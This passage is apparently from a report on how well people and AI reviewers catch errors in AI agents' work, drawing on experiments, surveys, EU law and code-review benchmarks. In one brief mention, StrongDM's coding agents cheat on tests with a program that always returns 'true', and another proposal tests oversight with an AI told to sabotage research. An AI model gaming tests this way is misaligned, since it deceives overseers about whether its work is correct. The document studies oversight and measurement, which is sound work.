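Whether an agent boss is in a crumple zone depends largely on who decided how much work they had to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management set the target that drove up reviewers' workloads. If one of those reviewers had approved work with a serious fault, it would have been unfair to blame the reviewer alone. An analyst who chooses to run nine agents when she can properly check only three is more to blame, because she gave up control herself. A reviewer can reasonably be held responsible for an error only if they had the time, information and authority to stop it.

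### What happens when the agent is an "employee"

Elish and Doctorow worry that too much blame falls on the reviewer, but reviewers may also feel too little responsibility. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reported that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker. Emma Wiles of Boston University, who led the research, told Dunham that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually think they made it themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made it.

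*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In an experiment about a week later, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions containing deliberate errors. The analysis covers 813 of the managers surveyed. The documents were the same for everyone, but one group read that they came from an AI tool, the second from an AI employee called ALEX-3 and the third from a human employee called Alex.

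Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The differences appeared among managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts. In this table, the first figure in each pair is the average with the "tool" label, and the second adds the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label:

| Outcome | All managers | Managers with AI agents on the chart |
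|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 41% → 41% | 37% → 30% |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 46% → 49% | 50% → 72% |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 59% → 57% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% → 17% | 19% → 27% |

The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of a reviewer's objections that are correct:

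F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

If the spreadsheet contains 20 wrong prices and the analyst objects to 10 prices, 7 of which are wrong, her precision is 70%, her detection rate is 35% and her F1 score is 0.47. A reviewer can't get a high F1 score by objecting to everything or by raising a single safe objection.

The definition helps explain why the reported figures differ. The paper's "16%" decline in error catching is the fall in the F1 score, while the share of errors caught fell by 7 percentage points, or 19% of its starting value. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a summary of their Harvard Business Review article, gives 18% and does not mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup. That omission matters much more than the difference between 16% and 18%, because a reader would conclude that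 the label affects managers in general.

The subgroup results warrant caution. If the subgroup made up the same 23% of the final sample, it had only about 60 managers per label. The label's extra effect on their F1 scores, compared with other managers, was 0.084 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.16). For the responsibility they gave themselves, the 95% interval for the extra effect just includes zero. Organisations also weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts. Those that did tended to be larger, and their managers in the study were more junior, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the sample by company size, industry or AI use.

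Besides their labels, the descriptions differed in that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, whereas the manager had only recently started using the tool. People might reasonably check a colleague of six months less closely than new software. But Alex, the human employee, had also been there for six months, and managers reviewed his work no less accurately than the tool's.

Dunham and Wiles treat the extra requests for a second reviewer as passing the problem on, but the experiment also supports a kinder reading. Managers earned money for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if they had caught more. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking for help was usually the right decision. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label made that decision correct about 17 percentage points more often. These managers checked less well but were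 better at recognising when somebody else should check the work. That helps only if the second reviewer does the checking, and the Delaware brief, which had three lawyers' names on it, suggests this can't be assumed.

Managers gave the AI 27% of the responsibility, but an AI can't pay a fine or lose its job, so somebody else still bears that share. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an "accountability wedge" and recommend naming a person who answers for each agent's work.

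### Does being accountable make people check?

Naming a responsible person improves review only if people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. Some expected to have to justify their performance afterwards.

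Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the problems that the aid hadn't reported, and followed its wrong advice less often. Making them answer for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit. So it matters what a reviewer has to answer for. An analyst whose manager asks only how many comparisons she has finished is accountable for speed, which gives her a reason to skim.

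Professionals may react differently from students. In an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues (1998) found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no difference. But pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This may mean that feeling responsible makes pilots check more carefully, or only that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more.

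The nearest equivalent with modern AI is *Check the Box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), in which people selected job applicants using a dashboard with an AI's recommendations. Those who had read beforehand that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. A sentence in the instructions is much weaker than the prospect of an interview, which the flight experiment used. But many companies rely on such a sentence when they remind staff that they remain responsible for anything they produce with AI.

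Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed decades of research on accountability and found that it encourages careful thought only under fairly specific conditions. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose own view they don't know. Otherwise, they tend to say what they think the audience wants to hear or defend a decision they have already made. A colleague who asks every Friday how the analyst checked two of her comparisons, picked at random, would meet most of these conditions, while a fine that arrives a year after a filing meets few of them.

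### What EU law requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

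Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Companies, not individual overseers, face fines for breaking these rules, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone, but a company can still blame or dismiss the overseer.

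None of this applies yet. The rules were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, much of the work people hand to agents will fall outside Article 14. The article would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the analyst's price comparison, most software development or the Deloitte report.

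In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and argued against relying on them. In his view, people mostly cannot do what the policies require, because they defer to the algorithm or overrule it in the wrong cases. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable. A government agency can then adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and both the agency and the seller can blame the overseer when the algorithm fails. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they use it.

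In the experiments, reviewers missed most of the silent defects and most of the dangerous commands, which supports the first objection. The second is harder to test because that requires knowing which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't promise human oversight.

The best reply is that oversight should be redesigned, rather than abandoned, when overseers are unreliable. Johann Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes designing oversight on that assumption, as democracies do with officials, by requiring overseers to give reasons for their decisions and letting others review them. The AI Act also sets separate requirements for risk management, accuracy and record-keeping, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Without a person who has the authority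 to reverse a decision, a rejected job applicant may have nobody to appeal to.

Green's own proposal allows oversight that demonstrably works, so the two sides differ mainly over who has to prove that it works, and when. Article 14 requires that a person be able to catch an error, but it sets no minimum detection rate or minimum time per decision. A company could therefore formally comply by using an overseer who approves a case every few seconds, unless regulators read "effectively" to mean that the company must show how many errors its overseers catch. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of understanding for AI companies, which would require similar evidence.

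## Which changes to human review catch more errors?

A company that had to prove how many errors its reviewers catch would soon want to raise the number. Researchers and developers have suggested many ways to do that, but they have tested only a few against known errors, mostly in short experiments. This table starts with the best-supported suggestions:

| Change | Did people catch more errors? | Main cost |
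|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer, or another forced pause | Yes in one experiment, no clear gain in later ones | Time and annoyance |
| Planting errors and telling reviewers what they missed | Yes in searches of images, untested in office review of agents' work | Preparing the errors and removing them again |
| Checking against written requirements | Not in the closest test | Writing the requirements |
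| Reviewing plans instead of single actions | Unknown | Longer reviews |
| Self-review by authors and clearer explanations | Developers say these help, but nobody counted errors | More work for authors |
| Auditing whether people understand the work | Untested | About 45 auditor hours per audit |

### Making people think before they accept

When people can already see an AI's answer, they tend to judge whether it looks plausible, and wrong answers often do. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this quick judgement and makes a person think before going on. Doctors use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

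In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with AI advice. In one version, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

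The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think were right more than three times as often as other AI users, but people without any AI still did much better. Across all questions, forced thinking made no significant difference, probably because people who had to think also rejected more good advice.

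On these figures, forced thinking raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right. It would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a more reliable agent, it could still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. But the 5-point loss is too uncertain to rely on.

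Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three steps, so their experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. Participants rated the forced-thinking versions as more complex than plain explanations. Those who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that let its staff choose might end up with the least protective version. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, the improvement was clear only among people who enjoy mental effort.

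Judging first takes a lot of time when the judgement is most of the job. The purchasing analyst can't form her own view of 400 prices without doing the comparison she gave to the agent. Before opening the spreadsheet, she could take a few minutes to write down what she expects for five suppliers she knows well, but this experiment did not test such a partial version.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The study's 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

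The closest test with agents looked at how people review their plans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers planted a fault in three of the plans, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

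The paper recommends the question about assumptions, but the group that got it did significantly better only than the group that got the "what if" question. After correction for multiple comparisons, no group was significantly more accurate than the people who clicked "Proceed". Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although the group that got it accepted faulty work most often.

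A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of an accurate verdict (odds ratio 0.45). This result is hard to interpret because the assumptions group was more accurate than the control group in the raw data. In the adjusted results, the faulty plans also appear easier to judge than the sound ones, which is again the opposite of the raw data. Both reversals would happen if the analysis had counted accurate verdicts as inaccurate, although the paper doesn't mention such a mistake. If so, the adjusted result would favour the question about assumptions, but checking this would require repeating the analysis.

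### Planting errors

Reviewers seldom hear about the errors they miss. An employer can change that by seeding, which means planting known errors in the work, counting how many a reviewer finds, and then pointing out the rest. Besides measuring the detection rate, seeding may raise it, because reviewers get feedback and see errors more often.

Airports already use a version called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag, and a message then shows whether the screener caught it.

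The clearest evidence that such practice can help comes from a laboratory study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried to stop people from missing so many rare targets, and several attempts failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did work, and people stayed more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. People had been missing targets because they were less willing to report them, not less able to see them, so this remedy also produces more false alarms.

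Dissanayake's programmers also did better after feedback, though practice and suspicion could explain that too.

Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones remain. Software engineers have used the idea since the 1970s:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found.

Suppose the analyst's manager plants 20 wrong prices, and the analyst finds 12 of them along with 6 real errors. Her detection rate is 60%, so there were probably about 6 / 0.6 = 10 real errors, of which 4 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be from about 39% to 78%.

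The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose the manager plants 20 typing errors and the analyst finds 18, but she finds only 2 of 10 real errors because the others involve the wrong currency. The formula gives a total of 2.2 real errors, which suggests that almost none are left, although 8 remain. The planted defects in Dissanayake's experiment also varied widely in difficulty.

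Reviewers can also get better at spotting planted errors without improving at anything else. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), who studied threat image projection as a way to assess individual screeners, recommended using a large collection of images that represent the real threats and combining enough results before judging anyone. Mistakes that agents really made and reviewers missed would be good models for the errors planted in agents' work.

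Seeding could also make it cheaper to pay people for checking. When a check costs $2 and catches 60% of errors, the bonus for each caught error has to exceed about $333 if 1% of outputs contain errors. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays for finding those, the bonus only has to exceed $2 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about $67. The employer also knows which errors are planted, so nobody has to verify each claim.

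The main practical risk is that a planted error is left in the finished work. Unlike the added weapon, which exists only on the screener's display, a planted price is in a real spreadsheet, so somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before the work goes out.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, argues that companies should evaluate oversight by measures such as detection, time and mental effort, rather than by the presence of an approval button. Seeding can measure detection. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used seeding as a one-off measurement, but the test did not show whether regular seeding would improve reviewers' work. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal for AI companies to tell an AI to sabotage research and see whether their oversight catches it, but they note that the proposal focuses more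 on automated oversight than on people.

### How large does a sample have to be?

A reviewer who can't check everything can check a sample, but its value depends on how carefully they read it. With an error rate e, a detection rate d for the items the reviewer looks at, and n items in the sample, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − e × d)ⁿ.

The chance that an item contains an error and the reviewer catches it is e × d. The chance of catching nothing in that item is therefore 1 − e × d, and the chance of catching nothing in the whole sample of n items is (1 − e × d)^n.

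Suppose 2% of the items are wrong and a reviewer has 100 minutes, enough to read 200 items carefully at 30 seconds each or skim 1,000 at 6 seconds each. If careful reading catches 60% of the errors in the items read, the reviewer has a 1 − 0.988²⁰⁰ = 91% chance of finding at least one. If skimming catches 10%, the chance is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%. Skimming would give the better chance if it caught more than about 12% of errors.

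Both methods miss most of the errors. In a batch of 1,000 items with 20 errors, the careful reader finds 2.4 on average and the skimmer finds 2, so about 18 remain either way. A sample is useful for deciding whether to trust the batch. If the reviewer finds an error, they should look for its cause. If that cause could affect other items, they should check those too or send the work back.

A sample in which the careful reader finds no errors gives only limited reassurance. If the sample is 200 items, the error rate could still be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 25 errors in the batch. Sampling is also likely to miss rare errors. If the error rate is 0.1%, careful reading of 200 items has only an 11% chance of finding one. That may be acceptable when an error would do little harm, such as a wrong price for printer paper, but not when a single error could endanger a patient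 or empty a bank account.

The formula also assumes that whether the reviewer catches one error doesn't depend on whether they catch the others. Suppose all the errors come from treating euros as dollars, and there is a 60% chance that the reviewer knows some suppliers bill in euros. If they know, they catch every such error they see, and otherwise they catch none. The chance of finding at least one error in 200 items then falls from 91% to 59%, and a larger sample can't raise it above 60%. Adding a second reviewer who knows the suppliers would help more than enlarging the sample.

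Where the sample comes from matters too. If the agent left out twelve invoices, the analyst could check every row of the spreadsheet without noticing, so she should pick invoices from the folder and look for them in the spreadsheet. Sampling finished work comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as paying the wrong supplier.

### Written requirements

A list of requirements lets reviewers check the work against something other than the agent's own account. In principle, this could expose many errors, including most of the *FeatureArc* failures that researchers examined closely.

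An analyst might catch more errors if she lists her requirements before delegating the job and ticks each one off only after looking at the evidence herself. The closest test did not cover this method. It used an interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built around requirements and assumptions, whose ticks relied on the agent's own account, and it did not help people catch more errors. Writing and checking her own list also takes the analyst time, and the list won't help her catch violations of requirements she didn't think to include.

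### Plans instead of single actions

Reviewing a plan lets a person correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. It also replaces many small decisions with one larger one. If a job involves 100 actions and the analyst has 15 minutes for approvals, she can spend 9 seconds on each action or the full 15 minutes on the plan.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving actions one at a time is already under strain. Its alternatives include reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and having agents point out what they are unsure about. It also cites Microsoft's view that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions.

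But people skim plans too. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with coding agents. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One of them read no more than a page, and later lost 30 minutes during a release because of a section they had skipped. Another had got so used to confirming that they pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

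Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to review. It lets a developer challenge an assumption, edit part of a plan or add a test that the finished work must pass, and the agent then revises the plan. They compared it with the normal planning tools in Claude Code and Codex by having 16 developers use both kinds. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned the plan's presentation. The developers felt more in control, but their reviews took longer. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and checked whether the code followed the developers' changes. None of these measures shows what share of the errors in a plan people caught.

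A perfect review of a plan would still miss some errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a single step. The agent may also depart from the plan, as coding agents often did in a study of 16,991 runs cited by Felder and colleagues. Good plans improved the results in that study, but poor plans led to worse results than having no plan.

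The information a reviewer needs may also be missing from the plan. Felder and colleagues interviewed someone who had received a plan that a network restriction made impossible. Another team had documented the restriction deep in its own wiki, so a reviewer would have had to know about it already or think to ask that team.

### What developers say helps

The largest study of how reviewers are adapting to AI collected their opinions and did not count errors. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and analysed 2,590 survey responses from one multinational software company. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

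Most of the developers interviewed had unusually heavy review loads. The survey ran in July and August 2026 and went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. About 9% responded, and people who were struggling with reviews may have been more likely to answer.

Among those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Only 322 people answered this question because the survey showed different questions to different groups. Some interviewees welcomed the change, since AI tools were clearing up small faults and leaving them more time for design. But the volume of work forced reviewers to be selective, and 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addressed the right problem. Respondents also said that code authors discussed their designs in advance less often (44% in the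 results table, though the paper's text gives 56%). As a result, a reviewer may first see a design when the code is already finished.

Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Almost half (47%) said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. More people reported an increase than a decrease in subtly incorrect code and in authors who couldn't explain their own changes. One interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". But some things had improved. For example, 47% said descriptions now lacked necessary context less often, and 20% said more often.

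The survey also asked about strategies other than using AI for review. Respondents said which ones they had used or seen, and which two were most helpful. These were some of the results:

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Explain the author's intent and decisions to reviewers | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
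| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require work to be ready before asking for a review | 41% | 15% |
| Block very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |

Self-review and explanations of intent were nearly tied for first. Both put more of the work on the author, who should know what the agent had to do and can correct a mistake before anyone else spends time on it. This only helps if the author understands what the agent produced. An author who couldn't explain the agent's code might reread it and learn little, or ask the agent for an explanation and pass that on. The analyst has no second reviewer, so for her self-review means doing a check she might otherwise skip.

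Respondents also rated ways of managing their own attention. They found it about equally helpful to concentrate on selected parts of a change, set aside more time, or review a narrower area of the code. Concentrating on selected parts is a deliberate form of skimming, and it works only if reviewers choose the right parts.

The 82% of respondents who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than the others, perhaps because people with the most to review are most likely to try it. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), so it may have helped without making up for the extra volume, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether this is so.

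Newman and colleagues acknowledge that a strategy can seem helpful without being effective. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people preferred the question that led to the worst results. A company could test whether a strategy in the table works by introducing it in half of its teams, planting errors in the agents' work, and comparing how many each half catches.

### Audits of understanding

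Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people responsible for the work as well as the work itself, in a comprehension audit that resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, which might last up to 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they got the results. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

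Someone on the team must understand each important part of the work, and must have understood it when the team approved the work, but it can be a different person for each part. The team doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what is generally known in the field.

If a team fails, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release. Teams can appeal, and a failure must not affect anyone's performance review.

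Auditors could examine only a small part of a company's research, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits they would need. If 10% of audits would end in failure, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. This calculation uses the sampling formula and assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures, the chance would fall to 74%, and they would need 38 audits to raise it back to 90%.

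Bodkin and colleagues expect a trial of 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and about 150 hours of the company's staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. This doesn't include the time to train the auditors and give them access. That much time may be reasonable for a company building the most advanced AI, but a purchasing department would need something much simpler. For example, the analyst's manager could pick two of her comparisons a month and ask her to explain them without the agent's help.

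Nobody has tested comprehension audits in practice, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. The trial they propose could show what the audits cost and whether auditors agree with each other. But if nearly every team passed, it would not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was too easy. The trial could distinguish the two by including some teams that had deliberately not read their agents' work, without telling the auditors which ones.

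Passing would not prove that the work was correct either, since a team can fully understand an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion. The grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to read more carefully if they might have to explain their work, but in the flight experiments on accountability, the evidence for this is stronger for students than for professional pilots.

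### Checking how the agent got its answer

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) shows why a reviewer may need to check an agent's method even when its answer is right. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those across the group. Its final figures were still within the accepted range, so the researchers at first thought it had succeeded.

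When they went through its steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed. Even a reviewer with the correct answer would have approved a method that could easily fail on the next group of flies.

Another kind of error shifted the labels for the flies' leg movements by one video frame. This can happen because the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. The code runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

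The lead researcher on the project, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick way to catch some faults. When a fly walks, its left and right front legs alternate, so one leg's line on a graph should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds but requires knowing how flies walk, and it would not reveal a shift of one frame. The analyst could similarly compare each supplier's total with the company's accounts, which might expose a missing invoice but not two errors that cancelled out.

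The laboratory also debated how much of the method to specify in advance. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run. Detailed instructions also take time to write, which reduces the benefit of delegating the task.

Working out afterwards how an agent reached its answer can take even longer. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer was only two city names, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost half an hour to read the messages.

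Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about an agent, can see what it does, and can control it. They want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They want employers to give reviewers time, training, and the authority to stop an agent or reject its work. Passi and Singh base these recommendations on fieldwork and earlier research, but they did not test whether the changes help people catch more errors.

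The first recommendation resembles the clickable requirements in the final Magentic-UI interface, which did not raise the detection rate. The recommendation about time is more promising, because people in offices and software teams seem to skim largely because they have too much to review. But none of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they are given less work.

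## Can another AI do the checking?

A second AI could do some of the reading that people have no time for. Many software teams already use one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots came to cover most pull requests. A few teams want to end human review altogether.

### The dispute over human review

StrongDM, which makes security software, has an AI team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes how the team checks its agents' work instead. The agents had learned to cheat on ordinary tests, for example with a program that always returned "true", so the team now uses scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often stores them outside the code so that the agents can't rewrite them. An AI model estimates what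 share of the scenario runs would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy doesn't report how many errors get through.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes the opposite view. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells developers not to deploy AI-generated code until a human has reviewed and approved it, and not to accept an AI's approval instead. It adds that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance.

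Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, voted on AI contributions in August 2026. Under the winning text in its *General Resolution* (2026), Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, but expects contributors to understand, review and test what the tools produce. That text beat its closest rival by 203 votes to 148, and a proposed ban on AI contributions failed. Neither OWASP nor Debian can enforce much, since OWASP publishes advice and Debian adopted a statement of its position. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that Debian added no new check and left contributors to apply the existing one.

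Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes a middle position on its security blog. It suggests that automated checks alone might be enough for many low-risk changes, while riskier ones need a person.

Open-source practice seems closer to Debian's position than to StrongDM's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. But in 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had run the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

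The dispute is partly about facts and partly about responsibility. StrongDM assumes that automated checks catch enough errors, and measurements could show whether it is right. OWASP wants a named developer to be accountable for every change because an AI tool can't be, and a more accurate AI reviewer wouldn't change that. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulations are not ready for it.

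### How many errors do AI reviewers catch?

An AI reviewer is a model that receives the original request and the finished work, and returns a verdict with reasons. Some reviewers only read the work, while others can also open files, run the code and write their own tests. A reviewer that can open files could compare all 400 of the purchasing analyst's invoices with the spreadsheet, which would take her more than three hours at 30 seconds each. It would also check the last invoice as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the automated checker's detection rate stayed flat while the testers' fell.

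The best test on real defects is less encouraging. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect into an open-source Python project. It tested four models, each with two review methods, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. The best two systems each found about 33% of the defects. They found 46% and 49% of the severe defects and about 27% of the moderate ones.

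Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

The projects had merged all of these changes, so the AI reviewers were looking for errors that earlier checks had missed. Finding a third of those would still help. The strongest model in the test was GPT-5.2, which is no longer current, and the systems the researchers built could not run code. Every pull request contained a defect, so the test can't measure how often the reviewers would have rejected good work.

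Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of mistake with newer models that could run code. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a set of tools for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests. After applying stricter tests and rechecking every case, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, so the wrong ones contained silent defects. Each model reviewed every change at three settings for how much work it should do:

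| Reviewer | Wrong changes stopped, low effort | Wrong changes stopped, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 18 of 55 | 30 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 3 of 35 | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 12 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

The table counts the few unusable verdicts as rejections. More effort helped all three models, but even the best reviewer let through 45% of the wrong changes. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment fixed 39% of silent defects, but those were different defects, so we can't tell from these figures whether people or AI reviewers are better.

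The AI reviewers may have done better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting the change could have been reasonable. The request clearly required it in only six cases, and Opus at high effort stopped five of those. But six cases is a very small sample, and a single AI model judged what the requests required.

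A developer who reads only the verdict can also miss a defect that the reviewer found. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they named the defect that made the change wrong in their comments.

### When most alarms are false

The value of an AI reviewer depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the collection that Shen and colleagues sampled, about 167 of every 1,000 Django changes that passed the standard tests failed the stricter ones. At the rates in the table, Opus at high effort would reject 91 of those 167 and accept the other 76. It would also reject 48 of the 833 correct changes. The error rate among accepted changes would fall from 16.7% to 8.8%, and about a third of the rejections would be false alarms.

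If the agents improved until only 20 changes in 1,000 were wrong, the same reviewer would stop 11 of them and reject 56 correct ones. Five out of every six rejections would be false alarms. The people handling these rejections would probably get tired of them and might start overriding them without checking. The test included only 35 correct changes, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

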